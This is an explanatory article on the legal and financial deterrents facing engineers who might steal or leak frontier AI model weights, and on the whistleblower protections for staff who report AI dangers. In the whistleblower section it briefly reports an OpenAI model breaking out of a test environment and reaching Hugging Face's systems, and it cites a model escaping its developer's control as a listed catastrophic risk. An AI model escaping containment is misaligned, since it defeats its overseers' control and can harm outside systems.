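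Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious".

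The sanctions block the companies' property in the United States and prohibit most dealings with them, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The government had first used this law only in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The law applies to foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. So it would do little to deter an engineer in San Francisco, but it could deter a foreign company from building a business on leaked weights.

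### How a loss becomes months in prison

Federal judges must start by calculating a recommended sentencing range under guidelines written by the US Sentencing Commission, but since a 2005 Supreme Court decision they have been free to depart from it. To calculate the range, they add up points, called offence levels, and use a table to convert the total into months.

Take an engineer with no criminal record who publishes a model online and is convicted at trial on one count under section 1832. The offence starts at level 6. A judge would probably add two levels for abusing a position of trust, and two because the engineer knew the secret would leave the country. A first offender usually gets two levels off. The financial loss supplies the rest:

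6 + 2 + 2 − 2 + (levels for loss) = 8 + (levels for loss).

With no proven loss the total is 8, and the recommended range is zero to six months. Now suppose the model cost $400 million to develop and the judge treats that whole sum as the loss. A loss of more than $250 million, up to $550 million, adds 28 levels:

8 + 28 = 36, or 188 to 235 months.

That is about 15.5 to 19.5 years. The law caps the sentence for a single count at 10 years, so the judge would start from 120 months. Prosecutors could get past the cap by charging several counts, as they did with Ding, because the judge can order some of the terms to run one after another. The table below uses the loss thresholds that applied at Ding's sentencing in September 2026.

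| Loss the judge finds | Levels added for loss | Total | Recommended months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None proven | 0 | 8 | 0–6 |
| $190,000 | 10 | 18 | 27–33 |
| $10 million | 20 | 28 | 78–97 |
| $400 million | 28 | 36 | 188–235 (120 on one count) |

The exact thresholds matter little for the largest losses. If the Commission raised them for inflation and the $400 million loss fell one step, the range would still begin at 151 months. The three-level reduction that usually follows a guilty plea in a case that serious would also leave the range above 10 years.

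Both sides would therefore argue mainly over the loss. Under the guidelines, the loss is the greater of the actual harm and the harm the defendant intended. For a trade secret, a judge may estimate it from the cost of developing the information or from the fall in its value. Ding's lawyers argued that the loss was zero because Google still had its documents, Ding had never used them to build a product, and the judge had found that he seemed unable to get his company going. By their calculation, his sentencing range was zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria's sentence was slightly above that range. The restitution order doesn't show that he found a loss of $190,000, because restitution can include a victim's costs in helping investigators, which the guidelines exclude from the loss.

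An engineer who published weights could not argue that nobody had used them. The company would still have its model, but it would have lost the secrecy that let it charge for access. Even so, $400 million might overstate the loss. If open-weight models were due to catch up in six months, the leak would have cost the company perhaps six months of reduced sales, and many customers would keep paying to have someone else run the model. A careful judge might set the loss well below the development cost, but even a $10 million loss would point to a sentence of more than six years.

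Sentences in earlier cases vary widely. Anthony Levandowski, who took files about Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty to one count and got 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. Hao Zhang also got 18 months, even though his convictions included economic espionage, according to the department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches, got 46 months for a single count of theft, the department announced.

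A nine-figure loss can lead to a long prison sentence. Xiaorong You, a chemist, took formulas for coating the inside of drink cans from Coca-Cola and another employer, planning to set up a company in China. Prosecutors said the formulas had cost nearly $120 million to develop. In 2022 a judge sentenced her to 14 years for economic espionage, trade secret theft and fraud. An appeals court upheld the convictions but sent the case back for resentencing because the judge had miscalculated the loss. Her original sentence was 14 times as long as that of Ding, who also took an employer's secrets to start a business in China.

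### Gaps in the law, and how they close

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the best-known American computer crime law, would be of little use against an engineer whose job includes access to weights. It punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not broken this law when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate in return for money. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining files that are off limits to them, not by misusing files they are allowed to open.

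An engineer who copied weights from storage they used every day would therefore probably not break this law, but one who used a colleague's login, or got into a system that their own account could not open, would break it. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put a file off limits.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has a broader law. It applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and then takes or copies data without permission. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that a person can break this law even if they were allowed to access the computer. The maximum sentence is three years. If an employee used deception to obtain confidential information, federal prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which has a maximum sentence of 20 years.

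Sergey Aleynikov's case shows that an insider should take little comfort from a gap in the law. On his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs in 2009, he uploaded part of the source code for its high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. He was leaving for a start-up that wanted to build a similar system. A federal court sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In 2012 an appeals court threw out both convictions. It held that the code was intangible and so did not count as stolen goods, and that the trade secret law, as then written, didn't apply because Goldman used the system only internally and had no plans to sell it.

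By then Aleynikov had spent about a year in prison. In August 2012 New York prosecutors charged him again, under state law, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld a conviction, reasoning that code stored on a server takes up physical space. In December 2012 Congress closed the gap in federal law that had led to his release, amending section 1832 to include secrets related to products and services that a company uses but does not sell. The amended law very probably covers an unreleased AI model that a company runs only on its own servers for its own research, which the earlier version might not have covered.

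Export controls have moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first rule specifically controlling model weights. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

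That left general export controls, which depend more on who receives something and what they will do with it. An engineer who sent weights to a foreign weapons programme could still violate these controls. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, longer than the maximum for economic espionage, and a fine of up to $1 million. The controls are harder to apply to someone who posts weights for everyone, because they generally exclude material that is already public. A court might have to decide whether publishing stolen weights would make them exempt.

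### Civil suits

A company can sue an engineer in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, without a prosecutor. It has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. It also doesn't have to prove that the engineer wanted anyone to benefit, a question that could decide a criminal trial over a free release. Disclosing a secret that the engineer had a duty to keep is enough, unless the disclosure was a confidential report of the kind that federal law protects.

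The company can recover its losses and any profit the engineer made. If the act was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount and make the engineer pay the company's legal fees. A $400 million loss could in theory become a $1.2 billion judgment. An engineer who acted for the public good might dispute that the act was malicious, but even the original $400 million would ruin almost anyone.

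Bankruptcy might not free a thief or leaker from having to pay damages, because American law doesn't let people use it to escape debts for wilful and malicious injury to someone else's property. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy in 2020 after Google won about $179 million from him in a contract dispute connected with his departure.

Courts can also order an engineer to hand over copies of the weights and stop sharing them, and in extreme cases can have a device seized without warning. These are a company's most useful remedies while the weights are still on one person's drive. Once the weights are published, they accomplish almost nothing, and the company can only sue for damages that the engineer can't pay.

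### Britain and the European Union

An engineer in London, where Google DeepMind is based, would face different laws. English law does not treat information as property that can be stolen, as a court held in *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a case about a student who had got hold of an exam paper in advance. Prosecutors could instead charge fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to 10 years in prison and applies to someone who dishonestly abuses a position of trust, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. An engineer who gave a model away would have to argue about whether they were dishonest and whether they meant the company to lose money, but not about whether strangers had benefited.

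The National Security Act 2023 adds an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power, or intending to benefit one, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Unlike the American espionage law, it does not apply merely because the engineer knew that some government would benefit from a public release.

European Union law on trade secrets is mainly civil. A 2016 directive requires member states to let companies sue, and protects people who reveal wrongdoing to serve the public interest. Criminal penalties vary by country. In Germany the usual maximum is three years in prison, rising to five in some cases, such as when the offender knows that someone will use the secret abroad. The German law covers people who intend to benefit someone else or harm the company, so it could apply to someone who releases a model for free. These prison terms are much shorter than the American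 ones, but companies based in the EU own the weights of hardly any frontier models.

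## How much money would an engineer stand to lose?

A company that catches an engineer taking a frontier model can fire them, which could cost the engineer millions of dollars in shares without any lawsuit. Most of the money at risk is pay the engineer has not yet earned. The company would have to win in court to recover money from shares the engineer has already sold, and staff at the leading AI companies have recently sold billions of dollars' worth.

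### What a company can take away

An engineer who leaves loses their salary, but for many AI engineers salary is the smaller part of their pay. Business Insider notes that start-up staff often accept a lower starting salary in exchange for equity (shares, or rights to shares) that could be worth millions if the company succeeds. The equity vests, meaning that it becomes the employee's property in stages, usually over four years. Someone who leaves halfway through keeps half of it and loses the rest, whether they resign or are fired.

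Employees own their vested shares but may not be able to sell them. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so staff usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. When a company goes public, a lock-up agreement normally bars its staff from selling for a set period. Securities law also limits sales. The standard prospectus wording published by the law firm Cooley classes such shares as "restricted securities", which holders can sell to the public only after registration or under an exemption.

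Many employees hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An engineer with 100,000 vested options to buy shares at $3 each, in a company whose shares trade at $83, could make $8 million by using them. Many American option plans cancel unused options, even vested ones, if the company dismisses the holder for serious misconduct. An engineer who had not yet used them could therefore lose the whole $8 million at once.

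Far fewer companies claim the right to cancel vested shares because of something an employee does after leaving. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted in Business Insider, called such a threat "egregious and unusual".

The company can take money from an engineer's bank account only through a court, but a trade secret judgment over a frontier model could take all of it.

### A worked example

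Suppose an engineer, Nora, has a salary of $350,000. When she joined, her company promised her 100,000 shares, and a quarter of them vest each year. After two years she has 50,000 vested shares. The company is still private, and in its latest employee share sale she sold 10,000 shares at $60 each, for $600,000.

Soon afterwards the company goes public. A year later its shares trade at $100 and the lock-up has ended. Another 25,000 of Nora's shares have vested, and she has sold 45,000 more, for $4.5 million. The table shows her position before tax at both dates, assuming she would be out of work for two years if the company dismissed her.

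| | Before the offering | A year after it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from shares she has sold | $0.6 million | $5.1 million |
| Vested shares she still holds | $2.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Unvested shares | $3.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Two years' salary | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| **Loss if the company dismisses her** | **$3.7 million** | **$3.2 million** |
| **Loss if it can also cancel vested shares** | **$6.1 million** | **$5.2 million** |
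| **Loss if a court also takes her cash** | **$6.7 million** | **$10.3 million** |

Nora would lose nearly as much if she were dismissed after the offering as before it, but she could bear the loss far more easily. Before the offering, she would have had $600,000 and some shares she might not be able to sell. A year after it, she would have $5.1 million in cash, and her unvested shares would make up about a quarter of everything she had made from equity, down from half. Her company could give her more to lose by promising her more shares, as many companies do each year.

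A lawsuit has the opposite effect. Nora has more property for a court to take, so her possible loss rises from $6.7 million to $10.3 million. If she planned to leak the model anonymously and thought the company had a 50% chance of identifying her, she might put her expected loss at about $5.2 million.

The table leaves out her career, which may be her largest loss. At the earlier share price, she makes $1.85 million a year, including the shares that vest. If no AI company would hire her after a theft and she earned $150,000 elsewhere, she would lose $1.7 million a year, or $17 million over ten years. That total includes the unvested shares in the table. A foreign company or an open-source project might still employ her, though probably not at that pay.

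### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had been using vested equity to keep former employees quiet. OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Piper wrote that this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

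Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and AI governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign. He left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle highly capable AI responsibly. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, which he said was at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. He expected to lose it, and accepted that to stay free to criticise the company.

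Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. But a second report by Piper described an April 2023 document, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI almost unlimited power over employees' equity. Gizmodo adds that Altman, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and the former head of personnel Diane Yoon had reportedly signed some of the provisions, and that some employees had only a week to decide. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have been telling the truth about what he knew, but he was still responsible for what he signed.

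OpenAI backed down within days and told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units (its form of equity at the time) and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the company had made the same promise in return. That is still its stated policy. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, and later helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter.

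The policy protects people who criticise OpenAI, but they must still keep its secrets. Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. Someone who took weights could not expect the policy to protect them from a lawsuit.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that a financial threat can fail to deter someone with strong convictions, even when it puts most of what they own at risk. But he wanted only to speak freely, and he didn't face prison. The threat also seems to have worked on many of his colleagues. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was releasing most of its past employees from non-disparagement agreements, which implies that most of them had signed.

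A company that punishes criticism this heavily may make theft more tempting. Suppose Nora resigns in protest before the offering and finds another job at once. She loses $3 million in unvested shares whatever she does next. Under terms like OpenAI's old ones, criticising the company would cost her another $2.4 million in vested shares, bringing her total loss to $5.4 million. Stealing the model could cost her $6.7 million, only $1.3 million more. If the company lets her criticise it without penalty, the difference grows to $3.7 million.

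Economists call this marginal deterrence. A worse act should carry a noticeably worse penalty, because someone who has already lost nearly everything for a mild act has little reason to stop there. Theft can also lead to prison, so the old terms would not have made the penalties for theft and criticism equal. But they made lawful criticism far more expensive while adding very little protection against theft, which was already illegal.

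Even without an exit agreement, pay discourages criticism. An engineer who complains publicly while trying to keep the job risks every unvested share. Nora would put $3 million at risk by giving a critical interview before the offering, and her employer would not have to prove in court that she had done anything wrong. Thieves risk the same shares but can hope to remain anonymous, while critics often have to give their names to be believed.

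### xAI and Xuechen Li

xAI's suit against Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, is the case that best shows how cash and theft might be connected. Li joined in February 2024 and helped develop and train Grok, the company's main model. The details below are allegations from xAI's *Complaint* (2025).

xAI arranged for buyers to take more than $4.7 million of Li's shares in June 2025, and he received the money on 23 July. He then asked to sell more. The company agreed to a further sale of $2.2 million because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. That money arrived on 25 July. On the same day, xAI alleges, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled.

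He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI due to start on 19 August. On his last day he signed a statement that he had returned all of xAI's material. xAI found signs of the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs, and demanded the files back. Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI twice that week. According to xAI, he admitted in those meetings, and in a handwritten note, that he had taken files and tried to hide it. He then agreed to let investigators search his devices and accounts, but xAI says he withheld the password to the most important account. The company sued him on 28 August for breach of contract, trade secret theft, fraud and violating California's computer crime law.

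Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) notes that xAI did not allege that Li ever worked at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that by early September the accusation extended to xAI's "entire code base" and Li also faced a criminal investigation. Code alone, unlike weights, is not a usable model.

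At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it might force Li to give evidence against himself. The judge issued the order that day. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out that the order included a finding that xAI was likely to win its trade secret claim, but the judge made that finding before a trial could test the evidence.

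xAI sued OpenAI separately that September, accusing it of encouraging xAI's staff to bring secrets with them. OpenAI (2025) called the claim that it had improperly encouraged them to leave false. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

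xAI tried again with more detail, and Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June, this time without permission to amend it. She held that asking a job candidate about past projects is a "routine" part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Her ruling did not settle the suit against Li himself. In that case there is a restraining order but no reported verdict, so whether he did what xAI alleges remains undecided.

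According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, if xAI's suit against OpenAI had continued, xAI would have struggled to prove that a particular stolen file had shaped a rival's model. A company suing someone for publishing its weights could at least show the court the public copy.

If xAI's account is right, the timing of the share sales could mean that having $7 million in cash made Li bolder, or that he had already decided to leave and sold while the company would still help him do so. The second explanation seems more likely, because he had accepted the OpenAI job before he resigned, and people who plan to leave a private company have an obvious reason to sell first.

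Either way, future pay would have done little to deter him, because someone who has decided to resign has already given up their unvested shares. This may partly explain why thefts from companies cluster in the last month of employment. Li still had a new job and about $7 million before tax to lose, and if he did take the files, that risk did not stop him. But the alleged theft was for his career, so it is weak evidence about how an engineer with moral motives would weigh the same sums.

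### Does a public offering weaken the hold of pay?

Anthropic's public offering on 19 November 2026 made this question matter for thousands of people at once. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. With 5,300 employees, the average is

$232 billion ÷ 5,300 ≈ $44 million each.

Most employees have much less than that. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. By that estimate, nearly half the staff have under $10 million. The total comes from about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other awards. Company filings usually count unvested awards, so an employee who left now would probably keep less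 than these figures suggest.

Very little of the money is cash yet. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. At a steady price, someone with $10 million in eligible shares could sell $1 million at first and $4.5 million in total by the spring. Many ordinary employees have to wait longer for even the first part, because they must sell through a plan fixed in advance, with a 60-day delay, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

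The remaining shares become available in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Together with the first day's allowance, these free about 1.6 billion shares. Another 1.7 billion follow the annual results, with further releases over the next year. These totals include shares held by investors as well as staff. In early December 2026, most Anthropic engineers are therefore closer to Nora's position before her company's offering than a year after it. Any change in their position will come gradually through 2027.

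Until employees sell their shares, their wealth also depends on the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of about 21 percent. Huxiu reports that employees told wealth advisers they were very confident in the company but wanted to sell their shares soon because they feared swings like this.

A leak of Anthropic's best model could itself cause such a fall. If the leak cut the share price by 10 percent, staff would together lose about $23 billion, including the leaker's loss on any shares they still held. That gives colleagues a financial reason to report a plan to leak the model if they hear of one. Their stake could also make them hostile to a colleague who lawfully reports a danger, since bad news about safety could lower the share price too.

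Employees can become rich in cash while their company is still private. In October 2025, OpenAI, then still private, completed a share sale in which more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, about $11 million each on average, according to Huxiu. Many of the longest-serving employees therefore no longer need a salary, and they may also have had time to gain wide access.

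That independence makes unvested shares a weaker restraint and would help a leaker pay for lawyers, but it also makes resigning easier. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised that possibility on the day of the listing. An engineer who thinks the company is doing wrong and has $5 million in the bank can leave, criticise it openly and pay other people to investigate it. Someone who depends on the next vesting date has a harder choice, and may stay and grow resentful. Liquid wealth could therefore lead more people to quit on principle without leading more to steal, especially since a thief with $5 million risks losing it in court.

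The effect also depends on who works there. Fore writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before the mission. If the question screens out people who care most about money, the company will hire fewer people who would sell its secrets, but more who, like Kokotajlo, would give up a fortune for their beliefs.

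Such people may want money so that they can give it away. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Huxiu reports that about half of the company's employees take part in a scheme that matches donated shares. An engineer who planned to give $10 million to charities that save a life for every $5,000, a common estimate for the most effective ones, would expect to save about 2,000 lives. Losing the shares would mean losing the chance to save those people, which might deter an altruist more than losing a house would. But the company can no longer threaten to take the shares once the engineer has given them away.

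## Can a worried employee speak out lawfully instead?

An employee who suspects that an AI company is breaking the law can report it confidentially to an official, a lawyer or a manager, and American law offers some real protection. That protection is much weaker if the conduct is dangerous but legal, or if the employee tells the public. Much of what worries employees at frontier AI companies is legal, because legislators have only begun to regulate the technology.

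Iris, an imaginary engineer in San Francisco, maintains the software that runs her company's safety tests. One test shows a new model giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Her manager marks the result as inconclusive, and the company releases the model and announces that it passed. Iris has a four-page test report and a message from her manager.

### Telling an official or a lawyer

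The test report may well be a trade secret, so Iris could fear prosecution or a lawsuit for showing it to anyone. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code has given people immunity from federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret

- in confidence,
- to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

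A person can also include the secret in a sealed court filing. Iris only has to suspect a violation, so she could send the four pages to California's attorney general or show them to her own lawyer and ask whether the company has broken the law.

Posting the weights would meet none of these conditions. An engineer who gave them to the attorney general in confidence would have a better argument, since weights can be a trade secret. But the immunity covers disclosing a secret, and Congress added that it doesn't excuse obtaining one unlawfully.

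An employee who stays within the rules may still have to prove it in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish the immunity. The immunity also does not stop an employer from firing someone, so Iris would need some other protection for her job.

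### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees from retaliation when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be a "covered employee", a person must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Iris probably qualifies because she runs the safety tests, though her company could argue that she only maintains software. A colleague in the billing department who saw the report would not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

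A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The first is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The second is a violation of the law itself, which the employee can report without showing that anyone might die.

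Iris may therefore have a stronger case based on what her company announced. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company knew about the nerve agent result and said the model had passed, she can report a suspected violation. An older California law protects nearly any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a manager, so it would cover even the colleague in billing.

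Large developers also have to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which gives staff another possible violation to report. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had released a model in breach of SB 53, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders have to rely on published documents to make such a claim, but an employee may know which tests the company ran and what happened to the results.

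### Dangers that break no law

Now suppose the test had instead found that the model often strengthens delusions in vulnerable users, and the company released it without telling anyone. This could ruin many lives, but one at a time, so it would never amount to a single incident with more than 50 victims. The company might well have broken no law. Iris could lose her job for reporting it to the attorney general, and section 1833(b) might not protect her from a trade secret claim, because she would have no suspected violation to report.

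Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation, and to let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets were protected. Their most contested request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

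Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter for describing broad risks and few specific events. The criticism is fair. Details would have made the warning more convincing, but disclosing them might have broken the signatories' confidentiality agreements.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. After the break-in, an employee could have reported a possible computer crime, but that would have been too late to prevent it.

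### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, mainly sets out what developers must publish and report to the state. Staff get more help from the state's general employment law, which protects people who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but they can skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious.

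Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among American states, but Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025. An Illinois employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger. If Iris worked in either state, she could report the delusions result to an official with much less fear of losing her job. But federal immunity from trade secret claims would still depend on a suspected violation, so in theory her employer could sue her even if it were barred from firing her.

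The European Union has instead turned more dangers into legal violations. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so hiding a failed test could be an infringement. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to people who report such infringements. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go to an authority without telling the company first.

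The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A colleague of Iris's in Dublin could report to an authority, wait three months (six in some cases), and go to a newspaper if nobody had taken appropriate action. The colleague could go to the newspaper at once if the danger to the public were imminent or obvious, or if the authority seemed likely to cover up the problem. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that what they disclose is necessary to reveal the breach. Disclosing the test report would meet that condition, but it's hard to see how disclosing the weights could.

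Iris could write to European regulators, who oversee her company's model if it is sold in Europe. That wouldn't stop her American employer from firing her in San Francisco.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not force these disputes into private arbitration through agreements signed in advance.

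The bill also covers security lapses, as the government technology news site MeriTalk reported when Grassley introduced it. An engineer who found that far too many colleagues could copy the weights would have a protected way to report it. That protection is itself useful against theft, because the people who notice weak controls are often the ones the controls are meant to restrain.

The bill was still in the Senate's health and labour committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote and would extend protection to contractors. A separate House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has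 its own section on whistleblowers.

Supporters of AI whistleblower protection differ on how urgent it is. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill. But when 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026, their requirements for any AI law were binding safety standards, independent testing and room for stricter state laws. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, lists whistleblower protection only among the measures that "deserve Congress’s attention". Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company, also signed it. This ordering is defensible because binding standards would make more of the dangers illegal, and ordinary whistleblower laws would then cover more of them.

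Even if the bill passed, it might not protect some well-placed witnesses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to outside evaluators whom companies hire to test models, and to employees who report violations of state AI law. Leaving out the second group would matter in California, where Iris's best argument depends on a state law.

Staff at a company listed on the stock market have one more federal route. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees who report that their company has deceived its shareholders. If Iris's employer were listed and had hidden the nerve agent result from investors, she could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects when they exceed $1 million. But a danger to the public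 that would never affect the share price would be hard to report this way.

### Channels inside the company

OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to agencies including the SEC and California's attorney general. In April 2024 the company opened the Integrity Line, a telephone and online service where staff can report anonymously at any hour. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, the company cited this line and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

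These arrangements fall short of what the signatories wanted because company staff receive the reports. That may be fine for many complaints, such as bullying by a manager, but it is less reassuring if the complaint is that the chief executive wants to release a dangerous model. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous channel, give them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an executive of wrongdoing, the company must keep the report from that executive.

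Anonymity might not help Iris much, because a complaint often reveals knowledge that only a few people have. If five people saw the test result and one of them complains, her manager has a one in five chance of guessing who it was, and probably a better one if she has already objected in a meeting.

Taking concerns to the board can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo criticising how the company protected its weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage. He shared it with the board after a serious security incident and, by his account, HR gave him an official warning for doing so. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi interpreted this as the company treating criticism as disloyalty. The Decoder reported that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The company later said that the concerns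 Aschenbrenner had raised were not the reason.

The table shows how far Iris would get in California with each of her two test results.

| Whom she tells | Nerve agent result, misreported by the company | Delusions result, no law broken |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or anonymous line | Protected from retaliation | No clear protection |
| Her own lawyer | Immune from trade secret claims | Can get confidential advice, but the immunity may not apply |
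| California's attorney general | Protected from retaliation and immune from trade secret claims | No clear protection |
| A journalist, with the test report | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| Everyone, with the weights | Risks prosecution and a lawsuit | Risks prosecution and a lawsuit |

### Staff who say they were punished

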